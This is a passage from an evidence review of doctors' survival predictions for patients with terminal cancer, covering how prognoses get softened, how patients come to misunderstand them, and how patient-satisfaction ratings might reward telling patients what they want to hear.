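The paper offers only weak evidence for the obvious explanation, that doctors become attached to patients and cannot bear to think of them dying. Familiarity seems to have made predictions worse, but the only figure reported for the length of the relationship concerns predictions that were too pessimistic. Each extra year raised the odds of such a prediction, compared with an accurate one, by 12% (95% confidence interval 2% to 22%). Doctors who had examined the patient recently were also more prone to pessimistic errors.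 Doctors who described themselves as optimists, about three-quarters of the total, were no less accurate than the others.

In a commentary printed with the study, the physician Julia Smith nevertheless describes the kind of error that attachment might cause. She was treating a woman in her sixties with metastatic breast cancer who had been admitted to hospital with stomach bleeding. Smith thought the problem was reversible and told the woman and her husband so, but she did not bring up resuscitation because she did not want to frighten her patient. That night the woman went into shock, and staff put a tube into her airway and moved her to intensive care. Her husband was devastated and angry. Smith had misjudged the danger and had also held back part of what she knew, and her patient could not have distinguished the misjudgment from the withholding.

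### How much is misjudgement and how much is softening

In *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer near the End of Life*, Lamont and Christakis (2001) tried to separate physicians' own survival estimates from what they would tell patients. They studied the 326 cancer patients from the same hospices whose physicians had completed the survey. Each physician first gave a best estimate of the patient's survival (the formulated prognosis). Twenty questions and about two minutes later, the physician said what he or she would tell the patient if the patient or family insisted on a figure (the communicated prognosis).

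For the 300 patients with usable answers, physicians would have

- given the same figure they had given the researchers in 37% of cases,
- given a longer one in 28%,
- given a shorter one in 12%,
- given no figure at all in 23%.

Even if a patient insisted, the physicians intended to give a frank estimate little more than a third of the time. The paper's medians also let us roughly split the error.

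| | Median | Added at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Actual survival | 26 days | |
| Formulated prognosis | 75 days | 49 days of sincere misjudgement |
| Communicated prognosis | 90 days | 15 days of softening |

Physicians would have overstated survival to patients by 64 days, mostly because they misjudged the outlook themselves. Misjudgement accounts for 49 of these days (77%) and softening the estimate for the other 15 (23%). In ratios, physicians expected patients to live 2.9 times as long as they did and would have told them a figure 1.2 times that estimate, or about 3.5 times actual survival.

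The split is approximate because the 90-day median leaves out the 68 patients who would have heard no figure, and because a difference between two medians is not the median of the individual differences. Physicians expected those 68 patients to die slightly sooner on average than the others, so the 15 days may slightly overstate the softening.

The 15-day figure also doesn't show how much patients differed. Nearly half of those who would have received a figure would have heard the physician's real estimate. Among the 85 whose physicians would have exaggerated, the median addition was 31 days, longer than the typical patient lived, and for 21 of them it was at least 60 days. Although softening was a small part of the total error, it was therefore serious for a minority of patients.

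Physicians were least frank about the patients they expected to die soonest. They expected an average survival of 81 days for patients whose prognosis they would have overstated, 92 days for those they would have told nothing, and 117 days for those they would have told frankly. The most experienced quarter of physicians had nearly three times the odds of giving no figure instead of a frank one (odds ratio 2.90, 95% confidence interval 1.24 to 6.79). In the earlier analysis of the same hospices, the most experienced quarter made the most accurate predictions, so patients may have been least likely to hear the best estimates.

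In *Truth in the Most Optimistic Way*, an editorial published with the paper, Peter Ubel (2001) defends some of these physicians. He had trained under an oncologist who had given a patient six months to live. Years later, the patient still telephoned every June to shout that he was alive. Ubel stopped giving specific predictions and now tells patients that people with their illness typically live "a matter of months, not years". He doubts that this counts as withholding information. He also points out that the researchers had asked physicians to assume that the patient would follow the most typical course, and a physician may answer without believing that a particular patient will be typical.

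This argument is convincing for the 23% who would give no figure, since a range in plain words can be candid. It is less convincing for the 28% who would give a specific figure longer than their own estimate. Ubel thinks these physicians probably mean well, but the figure they give is still not candid. Lamont and Christakis considered a more innocent explanation, that physicians had forgotten their first answer. But forgetting should produce about as many shorter figures as longer ones, and there were 85 longer figures and 36 shorter ones.

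A more serious limitation is that the physicians were only describing what they would do if a patient insisted on an answer. The patients had also already entered hospice care, so most had presumably learned that they were dying. The split applies to the last weeks of life and may not hold earlier in the illness. In Coping With Cancer, for instance, the estimates patients recalled hearing from their physicians were fairly accurate.

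### Studies that found no lean towards optimism

*Commentary (Zhong/Lynn): Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*, a reply to a review by Lamont and Christakis, disputed the claim that physicians are systematically optimistic. It used data from SUPPORT, a large US study of seriously ill hospital patients, in which 484 physicians estimated the chances that 1,757 patients with advanced cancer would live two months and six months.

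The physicians' average estimate was almost identical to the share of patients who survived at both time points. When Zhong and Lynn looked separately at lung cancer, colon cancer, and cancer with multiple organ failure, the average estimate was always within 9% of actual survival. They also compared each physician's estimate with a statistical model's and found errors in both directions, with no evident tendency toward optimism or pessimism.

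The studies may disagree partly because physicians estimated the probability of survival in some and its length in others. Suppose a physician gives each of ten patients a 50% chance of living two months, and five of them do. His estimates are well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as he predicts. If a researcher had instead asked him how long each patient would live, he might have said two months every time. For a patient who died after six days, that answer would be ten times the actual survival. The same knowledge can therefore look accurate in SUPPORT and far too optimistic in a study that averages ratios. Zhong and Lynn suggest this explanation, and also that physicians may make proportionately larger errors when all the patients are very close to death.

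Calibration is a fairly lenient test, since a physician who knew nothing about individual patients could pass it by giving everyone the average chance. But it is the right test for systematic optimism or pessimism. Errors that balance out between the two will mislead individual patients but cannot explain why patients as a group are too hopeful.

In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) tested oncologists at an earlier stage of the illness. They asked 11 medical oncologists in Sydney to estimate, for each newly referred patient with incurable cancer, how long 90%, 50% and the best 10% of similar patients would live. Kiely and colleagues later turned these worst, typical and best cases into a rule of thumb.

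The 102 patients lived for a median of 12 months. Half lived at least as long as their oncologist's middle estimate, and one in ten died before the worst-case estimate, as they should if the estimates were well calibrated. But 17% outlived the best-case estimate, when only 10% should have, so if anything, the oncologists were slightly too pessimistic about the patients who did best.

Still, only 29% of their individual predictions were close to the actual survival. An earlier study of 39 patients, which Stockler and colleagues cite, had a similar result.

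| Predictions | Median survival | Accurate | Too optimistic | Too pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christakis and Lamont, all doctors (468) | 24 days | 20% | 63% | 17% |
| Christakis and Lamont, oncologists only (105) | not given | 23% | 68% | 9% |
| Stockler and colleagues (102) | 12 months | 29% | 35% | 39% |
| Earlier study of oncologists (39) | 14 months | 31% | 38% | 31% |

The published percentages for Sydney add up to slightly more than 100. The two main studies also used slightly different thresholds for calling a prediction too optimistic, more than 1.33 times the actual survival in Sydney and about 1.5 times in Chicago. The Sydney oncologists showed no tendency towards optimism, even though the lower threshold made their predictions more likely to count as too optimistic.

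However, they recorded estimates for only half of the eligible patients, probably the more straightforward ones. The form also asked about "similar patients", and Stockler and colleagues accept that asking how long this particular patient would live might have produced different answers. Wording did affect the answers of patients in early cancer trials, who were less hopeful when asked about a group than about themselves.

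### Why predictions are worse near death

Stockler and colleagues thought that the Chicago doctors did worse because their patients were closer to death and because many of the doctors were generalists with less knowledge of advanced cancer. But the Chicago oncologists also made errors, which weakens the second explanation, so the stage of the illness probably matters more.

Other studies of dying patients support this. In *Physicians’ clinical prediction of survival in head and neck cancer patients*, median survival was three months, and 59% of the predictions were too optimistic. Physicians were right about only 12% of the 66 patients who lived six weeks or less. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* compared median predictions with median survival across 17 studies. Thirteen of the comparisons showed overestimates, by up to 93 days, and five showed underestimates,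 by up to 86 days.

The largest of those underestimates may be a mistake. The review lists 739 estimates with a median prediction of 25 days and a median survival of 111 days. But *Validation of a Predictive Model for Survival in Patients With Advanced Cancer* describes what appear to be the same 739 estimates, made by six radiation oncologists, as overly optimistic. The median prediction may have been 25 weeks, not 25 days, which would make it an overestimate, since 111 days is about 16 weeks. The same paper reports that physicians in a radiotherapy trial overestimated survival by an average of three months, so cancer specialists are evidently prone to optimism too.

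*Doctors over-estimate survival of terminally ill patients* (2003), a BMJ press release about an older review of eight studies, seems to contradict this pattern because it reports that doctors become more accurate closer to the date of death. The two claims may be compatible if one is based on errors in days and the other on errors in proportion to survival. A doctor who predicts 30 days for a patient who lives 10 is off by only 20 days, but the prediction is three times the actual survival.

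*Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer* gives three explanations for doctors' over-optimism, drawn from research on how people judge their own risks. Doctors may be protecting themselves from a painful fact. They may believe they look after their patients better than other doctors do, and so expect better results than a survival curve suggests. Or they may make a simple reasoning error, such as assuming that a patient who is still active cannot die within three months. Smokers make a comparable error when they estimate smokers' risks correctly but rate their own risk well below average.

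All three explanations fit doctors who rely on intuition. In another commentary on the Chicago study, Colin Murray Parkes instead recommends scoring systems that combine symptoms with measures of how well the patient functions. He notes that halving all the Chicago doctors' predictions would have made them marginally more accurate. Halving the Sydney oncologists' predictions would make them less accurate, though, because their middle estimates were already about right.

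The recently diagnosed patients in the 2012 survey resembled those at the Sydney clinic more than those entering a Chicago hospice. Oncologists also seem to predict cure more reliably than survival time. Sincere over-optimism among oncologists is therefore unlikely to explain why so many of the surveyed patients thought chemotherapy might cure them.

### Why physicians soften what they believe

Physicians often soften a prognosis because they think hope is good for patients. *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer* describes interviews with 51 oncologists at Harvard teaching hospitals. Almost three-quarters thought a positive attitude affected the outcome of cancer. Most thought that hopeful patients lived better and coped better with the complications of treatment, but not that they lived longer. Even so, 88% said they tried to make their patients' attitudes more optimistic.

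In another study in the review, two-thirds of 32 US physicians said that they presented information optimistically when they were unsure how the illness would progress. If good oncologists' prognoses are roughly accurate for only about three patients in ten, almost every case is uncertain, and a physician who follows this practice could soften nearly every prognosis without feeling dishonest.

Uncertainty can also lead physicians to give no estimate. In the study by Lamont and Christakis, physicians who were less than 50% confident in their own estimate had over four times the odds of giving no figure instead of a frank one. Withholding a figure they do not trust may be more honest than giving it, but the patient then has to guess.

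### How false optimism develops between doctor and patient

In SUPPORT, physicians' survival estimates were right on average, but the cancer patients generally overestimated their survival. Zhong and Lynn acknowledge that poor communication may be the reason, but point out that these patients had known about their metastatic disease for more than a month and could have looked for information elsewhere.

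Other sources of information might not have helped patients. Asch, in *Commentary (Asch): Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*, cites a study of cardiopulmonary resuscitation in three television programmes, in which 67% of patients appeared to live long enough to leave hospital, five to ten times the rate in real hospitals. Asch also suggests that some people are more hopeful than others, whatever anyone tells them.

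For *Collusion in doctor-patient communication about imminent death*, Anne-Mei The, Hak and colleagues (2000) observed 35 patients with small-cell lung cancer on the ward and in the outpatient clinic of a Dutch university hospital, in two stages over four years. This cancer often shrinks quickly with chemotherapy and then returns. The patients' false optimism about recovery usually developed during the first course, when there was a great deal to arrange and the treatment often seemed to be working.

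In the ethnography that Weeks and colleagues cite, physicians and patients quickly turned to discussing the treatment schedule and ignored the longer term. The schedule is useful and everything on it may be true, but it gives a patient something to look forward to after each visit, and she can easily mistake the end of treatment for the end of the illness.

"Collusion" may be too strong a word for this. According to *Focus on the blind spots of clinician-patient interactions*, most medical authors use it for a secret agreement to withhold information, although some also use it for a "don't ask, don't tell" situation. The Dutch pattern is closer to the second. Suppose an oncologist correctly expects a patient to live about a year. He mentions that the cancer is incurable, then spends twenty minutes on dates and side effects, and she asks no further questions. She may go home expecting to recover,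 even though he neither misjudged her survival nor overstated it to her. Sorting physicians' errors into misjudgement and softening would therefore miss this case.

X-ray images could strengthen the impression. A later paper from this research, *Radiographic images and the emergence of optimism about recovery in patients* (The, Hak and colleagues, 2003), describes how doctors used the images to convince patients whose sensations did not match what the doctor had said. The researchers concluded that patients learned to trust the images over their own bodies. A clear image can be good news about recent months of treatment, but a patient who relies on it may discount symptoms that would otherwise have warned her.

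An observational study of 35 people with one type of cancer in one hospital can show how this happens but not how often. *Discussing prognosis and treatment goals with patients with advanced cancer*, a later analysis of transcripts, found much the same sequence. In one example, an oncologist told a patient with stage IV colorectal cancer that the tumour had grown to two or three times its earlier size and said, "that means you need treatment, okay?" He then went straight into a detailed treatment plan, which left the patient no opening to ask what the growth meant for survival. Such quick moves from bad news to treatment were very common in the transcripts.

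Patients also have their own reasons for not asking about their prognosis. In interviews for *Information from physicians and retention of information by patients*, one man said of his doctors that "they can't really tell", and another said he could just as easily die under a car. A third thought the physicians were sweet and did not want to add to their burdens. If a physician waits for patients like these to ask, he or she may never have to state a prognosis.

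## Whether accurate understanding helps patients

If physicians wait for questions and patients don't ask any, many people will go through chemotherapy without knowing that it cannot cure them. Researchers disagree about how much this harms them. Those who want to correct the misunderstanding argue mainly from consent, because a patient who is wrong about what a treatment can do may accept one she would otherwise refuse. Others would not correct it, since people who know they are dying often report feeling worse.

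### How a false belief in cure can change a choice

Weeks and colleagues concluded that misunderstanding could keep patients from making informed decisions that fit their own preferences. They argued that some patients would accept toxic treatment for a 1% chance of cure but not for extra time alone. Such a patient would accept treatment whether she thought a cure was likely or barely possible. Even the patients who told interviewers that a cure was only "a little likely" may therefore have agreed to treatment for a benefit it could not provide.

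The two older studies that Weeks and colleagues cite only partly support this. In 1990 Slevin and colleagues asked cancer patients, doctors, nurses and members of the public what benefit would justify chemotherapy. The patients were far more willing than the others to accept intensive treatment for a very small chance of benefit. In the other study, from 1995, researchers asked 115 women with early-stage breast cancer to imagine a woman with metastatic disease and 18 months to live. The women considered treatments ranging from mild hormone therapy to a life-threatening experimental treatment, each with a 50% chance of adding a given amount of time.

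Many of these women would have accepted toxic treatment for extra time alone. About 15% preferred high-risk treatment for as little as one extra month. Between 34% and 82% would have accepted treatment for six extra months, depending on the treatment, and almost all would have for five extra years. So only some patients distinguish sharply between cure and extra time. Women who really had metastatic disease might have been even more willing, since Beadle and colleagues cite several studies in which patients accepted smaller benefits than healthy people thought worthwhile.

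Better evidence for the consent argument comes from people who had already received the treatment. For *Preferences for chemotherapy in patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer*, Silvestri, Pritchard and Welch (1998) interviewed 81 lung cancer patients who had received cisplatin-based chemotherapy. The researchers described a patient who would live four months without treatment and asked how much extra survival would make the side effects worthwhile. The median answer was 4.5 months if the side effects were mild and 9 months if they were severe. Only 22% would choose chemotherapy for three extra months of life, but 68% would choose it if it substantially relieved symptoms without extending life.

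The average gain from cisplatin in the meta-analysis described earlier was 1.5 months, a third of what the median patient wanted in order to accept chemotherapy with even mild side effects. Silvestri and colleagues suggest that some of these patients may have had treatment they would have refused if they had understood it, or may have changed their minds after experiencing it. Patients' answers also varied enormously, from accepting chemotherapy for one extra week of life to refusing it for two extra years, so a physician can't infer a patient's choice from what most patients say.

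Patients can consent to treatment with a fair understanding of its harms and still overestimate its benefit. *Patients’ perspectives on palliative chemotherapy of colorectal and non-colorectal cancer* found that patients who had already had chemotherapy seemed to know enough about side effects but expected to live longer than they did.

Immunotherapy may now give some patients a real chance of cure, so the consent argument applies only to those whose tumour and treatment give them no such chance.

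### What patients chose when they expected to live

In *Relationship between cancer patients' predictions of prognosis and their treatment preferences* (1998), Weeks, Cook and colleagues tested whether more optimistic patients prefer different care. The 917 SUPPORT patients with advanced lung or colon cancer, whose overestimates of survival are described above, estimated their chance of living six months. They also said whether they would prefer treatment to extend life, even if it meant more pain, or care aimed at comfort.

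Patients who were confident of living six months had 2.6 times the odds of preferring life extension as those who thought they had at least a 10% chance of dying by then. Patients who preferred life extension were more likely to receive aggressive treatment, but after adjustment for how ill they were, they were no more likely to be alive at six months.

The consent argument predicts this outcome, but optimism may not have caused the choice. A patient who is determined to keep fighting may talk herself into a hopeful estimate. *Prognostic understanding interventions in patients with advanced cancer*, the 2026 review discussed earlier, cites further studies in which patients with an accurate understanding were more willing to accept less aggressive care and more likely to prefer dying at home. In these studies too, the decision to stop treatment may have come before the patient accepted the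 prognosis.

Zhong and Lynn interpreted the 1998 results differently. Preferences shifted once patients acknowledged a 10% chance of dying within six months, although most were still far too hopeful. They suggested that patients may only need to acknowledge some threshold risk of dying, and that accuracy above or below it matters little. A woman whose real chance of living six months is 30% but who puts it at 80% has already accepted that she may die soon. Correcting her estimate might upset her without changing her decision.

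This point is reasonable for survival, but the opposite is true for cure. If some patients will accept toxic treatment for a 1% chance of cure, their threshold is close to zero, so a small error about that chance can lead them to the wrong decision.

Zhong and Lynn also doubted that patients benefit from learning their prognosis early. Losing weight and becoming unable to manage daily activities, which usually happen in the last month or two, may give most people enough warning to deal with family and religious matters. When Zhong and Lynn wrote in 1999, nobody had tested whether dealing with these matters months earlier would be better. If the real problem was that doctors offered largely worthless treatments near death, they thought it would work better to stop offering them than to expect dying patients to make sense of statistics.

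Zhong and Lynn had evidence that information alone changes little. They called the SUPPORT researchers' efforts to educate patients, families and physicians "utterly ineffectual". Where patients died depended strikingly on how many hospital beds were available. But a patient deciding whether to start chemotherapy is usually not yet in her last two months, and by the time she feels herself declining, she may already have spent much of her remaining time on the treatment.

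### Whether telling patients changes what they understand

The consent argument is useful in practice only if physicians can correct the misunderstanding. For *Discussions of Life Expectancy and Changes in Illness Understanding* (2016), Epstein, Prigerson and colleagues interviewed 178 patients at nine US cancer centres before and after a visit about scan results. All had incurable cancer that had grown despite chemotherapy, and their oncologists expected them to live six months or less.

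Patients earned one point for each of four answers:

- describing themselves as terminally ill,
- reporting that their oncology team had said the cancer could not be cured,
- knowing that it was at a late or end stage,
- thinking of their life expectancy in months and not years.

Only 9 of the 178 patients had all four points before the visit, and 13 did afterwards. Fifty gained at least one point, 32 lost at least one and 96 stayed the same. The changes differed according to when patients recalled discussing their prognosis or life expectancy with their oncologist.

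| Discussion the patient recalled | Patients | Adjusted change in score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the latest visit only | 18 | +0.62 | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| At the latest visit and before | 24 | +0.37 | 0.04 to 0.70 |
| Before the latest visit only | 68 | +0.15 | −0.09 to 0.39 |
| Never | 68 | +0.02 | −0.21 to 0.24 |

Recent conversations seem to matter most, which makes sense if awareness fades. But the largest gain was a little over half a point out of four, in a group of 18 people. The paper tests each group's change against zero. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, patients whose only discussion was at the latest visit improved more than those who had never had one, but the difference for patients with both recent and earlier discussions could be due to chance.

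As in other studies that rely on recall, patients who had taken in the news were probably more likely to remember hearing it. A bad scan could also have prompted the conversation and, on its own, made the patient more realistic. The item on cure asked patients what the oncology team had told them rather than what they believed, so the Australian patients who recalled hearing that their cancer was incurable but did not accept it would have earned this point.

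Some patients never had the chance to benefit. Of the 25 Black patients, 15 (60%) said they had never discussed their prognosis with their oncologist, compared with 44 of the 134 white patients (33%). The groups are small, but the difference fits earlier evidence that poor communication explains part of the racial gap in understanding.

A randomized trial avoids the problems of memory and bad scans. In *Effectiveness of a Multimedia Educational Intervention to Improve Understanding*, Enzinger, Uno and colleagues (2020) tested a video and booklet about palliative chemotherapy in patients with advanced colorectal or pancreatic cancer. The materials covered the treatment's purpose, benefits, side effects and alternatives, as well as other patients' experiences. According to an NHS summary of the trial, 186 patients took part, and the frank information did not change their expectations of cure.

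Patients could also choose to look at survival statistics. The researchers reported separately that offering these had no overall effect on how long patients expected to live. According to the 2026 review, pancreatic cancer patients who were offered the statistics became more realistic, while those with colorectal cancer seemed to become less so. The reviewers note that perhaps 10–20% of people with advanced colorectal cancer live more than five years, and a hopeful reader may focus on that figure. Subgroup results like these are often due to chance, but this one suggests that accurate statistics can encourage false hope.

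The review covers 13 reports, two of them from this trial, with a total of 1,780 patients. Most of the interventions failed to improve understanding, and the reviewers judged ten of the reports to be at high risk of bias. One that did improve understanding was a take-home booklet and recording, tested among 207 patients with metastatic colorectal cancer in Australia and Canada. Oncologists trained to use these materials went through them with the patients, who understood more one to two weeks later.

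The reviewers infer that direct conversation works better than handing out materials. That may be true, but several interventions based on conversation also failed, including a nurse-led programme with 457 patients, the second-largest study in the review. The successful booklet trial measured what patients knew about the effects of chemotherapy and survival, whereas Enzinger and colleagues asked patients about their expectations of cure, and a patient can know the figures but still expect to be an exception.

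Early palliative care, in which a separate team helps with symptoms and coping from soon after diagnosis, had a clearer effect on beliefs. In a US trial of 151 patients with metastatic lung cancer, 22% of those who received it thought at 12 weeks that their cancer was curable, compared with 40% of the others. At 18 weeks, the figures were 18% and 36%. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in their views about the goal of treatment, which are the beliefs that matter for a decision about chemotherapy. Some people evidently accept that their cancer is incurable while believing that the aim of their chemotherapy is to get rid of all of it.

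### Whether knowing makes patients feel worse

Beadle and colleagues provide some of the evidence for not challenging patients' hope. In a separate analysis of their Australian survey, they found better quality of life among patients who combined belief in a cure, a strong will to live and commitment to alternative therapies. They also cite a randomized trial of giving patients recordings of their consultations as evidence that bad news can increase distress when the prognosis is poor.

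The introduction to Epstein and colleagues' study cites conflicting findings. Accurate understanding has been linked with anxiety and worse quality of life, but patients who report end-of-life discussions are not more depressed or worried, and other studies found that such discussions did not destroy hope or shorten life. The findings conflict partly because some researchers measured what patients believed and others measured what patients had discussed. A discussion may not affect a patient's mood if it doesn't change what she believes.

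Most of the evidence linking awareness with distress is cross-sectional, meaning that researchers measured both at a single time. Sicker patients are more likely to know that they are dying, and also more likely to be distressed because they are in pain or can no longer look after themselves. Awareness and distress can therefore be associated even if awareness does no harm. Suppose half of very ill patients and a tenth of fairly well patients are distressed, whatever they know about their prognosis. If a larger share of the very ill patients understand their prognosis, distress will be more common among patients who understand it than among those who don't.

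| | Very ill (100) | Fairly well (100) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aware of the prognosis | 60, of whom 30 distressed | 20, of whom 2 distressed | 80, of whom 32 distressed (40%) |
| Unaware | 40, of whom 20 distressed | 80, of whom 8 distressed | 120, of whom 28 distressed (23%) |

Aware patients in this invented example are much more likely to be distressed (40% versus 23%), although awareness makes no difference within either group. Researchers can adjust for how ill patients are, and when they did so in Coping With Cancer, the gap in sadness narrowed substantially. But physical condition is hard to measure fully, and whatever they miss will make awareness look more harmful than it is.

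Mood can also affect what patients say about their prognosis. A depressed patient may give a gloomier estimate of her chances, which happens to be more accurate because most patients overestimate. If Weinfurt, Kim and Meropol are right that hopeful answers often express a positive attitude, a survey that links belief in a cure with well-being may partly be measuring that attitude in both.

Randomized trials can avoid these problems, but only if they change what patients believe. In the trial by Enzinger and colleagues, the frank materials did not increase distress, which is good evidence that a physician can offer such information without upsetting patients. But the materials did not make patients' beliefs about cure more accurate, so the trial is poor evidence that accurate understanding is harmless.

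The early palliative care trial is more informative because it did change patients' beliefs. Its main results, published in 2010, showed better quality of life and fewer depressive symptoms in the patients who received the extra care. Those patients also had help with symptoms and coping, so the trial can't show how they would have felt with the knowledge alone. It does show that a group of patients can become more realistic about their prognosis and feel better over the same period, provided they have that kind of support.

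The most likely interpretation is that learning the truth hurts patients, at least for a while, and that much of the lasting distress in these studies comes from the illness. Knowing may still badly harm a minority of patients, which the averages would not show. According to the 2026 review, clear information can cause despair in some patients, even though it allows others to plan and to avoid treatment that would not help them.

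### Patients who do not want to know

In Coping With Cancer, 71% of patients wanted an estimate of how long they had left. The true share of patients who want one is hard to establish because people who avoid the subject also tend to avoid studies about it. To try to avoid this bias, staff recruiting for a Dutch trial described in *Patients’ Preferences for Information About the Benefits and Risks* told patients that the research was about involving them in their treatment and did not mention that it might offer survival figures. But the trial excluded anyone whose physician considered them emotionally unstable, and this group may include many of the people who least want to know.

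A patient who doesn't want a survival estimate may still want to know whether treatment can cure her. A physician who asks only "do you want to know your prognosis?" won't find this out. It is better to ask separately whether she wants to hear what the treatment can achieve and whether she wants to talk about how long she might live. If she says no, the physician can ask whether anyone else should hear it and offer to raise it again later. Making survival statistics optional, as in the trial by Enzinger and colleagues, similarly lets patients leave them unread.

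Asking patients whether they are ready to discuss their prognosis need not leave them less well informed. The 2026 review includes a trial of the approach described earlier, in which nurses checked readiness first, with 460 terminally ill patients. Between two and five months before death, patients in the intervention group had about twice the odds of understanding their prognosis accurately as those in the control group. The reviewers rate the trial at high risk of bias, but its result counts against the fear that patients who can say "not yet" will never learn the truth.

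Respecting a patient's refusal of information differs from deceiving her, because a patient who refuses chooses what not to hear. A woman who says "I'd rather not hear numbers" knows that they exist and that she might not like them, and she can change her mind and ask. If her oncologist instead tells her that she has eight months when he expects four, he has made that choice for her. She has no reason to ask again, and she may put off a visit or a will because she trusts him.

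The difference is less clear when the physician never asks whether the patient wants to know. In the Dutch lung cancer clinic, patients and doctors moved on to the treatment schedule without anyone refusing information. The patients had not chosen to remain uninformed, though an observer could describe them that way, and some may have thought there was nothing more to hear. A physician can't rely on a patient's right not to know if the patient had no opportunity to use it.

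The need for consent also limits how much a patient can decline to hear. She can agree to chemotherapy without knowing her life expectancy, just as people agree to operations without wanting the details. But it is less clear that she has consented if she thinks the treatment will cure her and would otherwise refuse it. A physician can usually correct this in one sentence, by saying that the treatment is meant to control the cancer and will not get rid of it, and leave out the rest. If she asks him to confirm that she will be cured, saying yes would be a lie, even if she said earlier that she didn't want to know.

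The 39 Australian patients who had heard the truth but did not accept it are in a different position. Beadle and colleagues describe some of them as actively reshaping bad news into something more hopeful, and suggest that this may leave them vulnerable to biased information. Repeating the prognosis at every appointment would probably make the appointments unpleasant and achieve little else. Going over it again is easier to justify when such a patient is about to pay for an unproven remedy or start another round of toxic treatment, because she could then lose money or some of the time she has left by acting on her belief.

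## What happens when patient ratings are rewarded

Weeks and colleagues linked their warning about lower ratings for honest oncologists to the growing use of measurement in health care. The warning matters in practice only if something physicians value depends on their ratings and they change what they say to protect it.

### How ratings reach hospitals and physicians

Medicare, the US federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, ties a small part of hospitals' pay to how patients rate them. It withholds 2% of each hospital's base payments for inpatient stays and redistributes the money according to a performance score. A patient survey called HCAHPS makes up a quarter of the score, and the rest covers safety, clinical outcomes and cost. Medicare added no new measures to this scheme for the 2027 financial year, which began on 1 October 2026, according to McDermott+'s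 *CMS releases FY 2027 IPPS final rule*.

Suppose a hospital receives $100 million a year in base payments, so Medicare withholds $2 million. Suppose also that the average hospital has a total score of 35 out of 100 and gets back exactly what Medicare withheld. Each point of the total score is then worth about $57,000 to this hospital. The survey counts for a quarter of the total score, so if the hospital's survey score falls by 10 points out of 100, its total score falls by 2.5. The hospital loses about $143,000, or 0.14% of its base payments.

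The hospital in the example would lose more by not reporting at all. Hospitals that don't submit quality data, including the patient survey, lose a quarter of their annual update, according to CMS (2026), the agency that runs Medicare. The 2027 update is 3.2% before a productivity adjustment of 0.9 points, which reduces it to 2.3% (Zaman, Ramsey and colleagues, *CMS Releases FY27 Inpatient Prospective Payment System Final Rule*). A quarter of 3.2% is 0.8 points, so a hospital that doesn't report gets 1.5% (*FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary*). That difference would cost the example hospital $800,000, more than five times as much as the ten-point drop.

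Very little of this money depends on what an oncologist says about prognosis. Patients answer HCAHPS questions about all the doctors who treated them during a hospital stay, whereas most conversations about chemotherapy take place in outpatient clinics. Medicare also has different payment rules for eleven specialist cancer hospitals, including MD Anderson, where Tanco and colleagues ran the first video trial. The scheme only began to adjust payments in October 2012, the month the survey by Weeks and colleagues was published, so it can't have influenced the ratings in that survey, which patients gave in the mid-2000s.

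Physicians have more reason to worry about other uses of ratings. Medicare publishes hospitals' survey results, and its separate payment scheme for physicians lets group practices count a patient survey as one of their quality measures. Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) note in *The Cost of Satisfaction* that health plans use surveys to evaluate physicians and set their incentive pay, and that consumer websites often offer patient ratings as the only way to compare doctors. Private employers set their own bonus terms, so there is no standard rate like Medicare's 2%.

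### What happens when physicians refuse requests

The clearest evidence that patients rate physicians lower for an unwelcome answer comes from outside oncology. Jerant, Fenton and colleagues (2018) studied 1,319 visits to family physicians at a Californian medical centre. Patients made at least one request in 68% of the visits, and the physicians granted 1,441 of the 1,691 requests (85%), according to the American College of Physicians' *I.M. Matters* (2017). The patients then answered six questions from the family of surveys that Weeks and colleagues had used.

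Refusing a referral lowered a physician's satisfaction score by about 20 percentile points, compared with granting one. Refusing a new medicine other than a painkiller or antibiotic had a similar effect. Refusing pain medication lowered the score by about 11 points, and refusing laboratory tests lowered it by about 9. Refusing antibiotics or scans made no clear difference, but the study included only 250 refusals across seven kinds of request, so it could easily have missed a difference. The researchers adjusted for patients' personality and how much they worried about their health, which makes it less likely that the refused patients were simply harder to please.

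Lack of time, as well as ratings, gives physicians a reason to say yes. Joseph Ross, who wrote the journal's note on the study, told The Rheumatologist that physicians are also wary of refusing because explaining why a service is unnecessary takes longer than ordering it. An oncologist with a full waiting room has the same reason to move quickly from the prognosis to the treatment schedule, even if nobody rates the visit.

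### Antibiotics in telemedicine

In *Association Between Antibiotic Prescribing for Respiratory Tract Infections and Patient Satisfaction*, Martinez, Rood and colleagues (2018) studied 8,437 video or telephone consultations with 85 doctors. Most respiratory tract infections are caused by viruses, which antibiotics don't treat. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 66% of the visits nevertheless ended with an antibiotic prescription. The patients who got one were the most likely to give the doctor five stars.

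In *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024) later repeated the comparison in a company that trained its clinicians to explain why an antibiotic was unnecessary. They analysed 47,695 rated visits for colds and bronchitis, for which antibiotics are not indicated.

| | Martinez and colleagues | Kambam and colleagues |
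|---|---|---|
| Visits ending with an antibiotic | 66% | 15% |
| Five stars after no prescription | 72% | 92.4% |
| Five stars after another medicine | 86% | 95.6% |
| Five stars after an antibiotic | 91% | 97.7% |

In the earlier study, ratings were 19 points higher among patients who got an antibiotic than among those who got no prescription, and 14 points higher among those who got some other medicine. Many patients evidently wanted to be given something, even if it was not an antibiotic. That may be relevant to cancer care, because the frank physician in the Houston videos ruled out further treatment without offering anything in its place.

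The gap shrank to about five points at the company that trained its clinicians, and Kambam and colleagues doubt that a difference of this size is meaningful. They can't show that the training caused the improvement, because they compared their results with those of other companies in earlier years. Several of them also worked for the company they studied. Patients who got no prescription still gave one star more often (265 of 10,967, or 2.4%) than those who got an antibiotic (10 of 7,074, or 0.1%).

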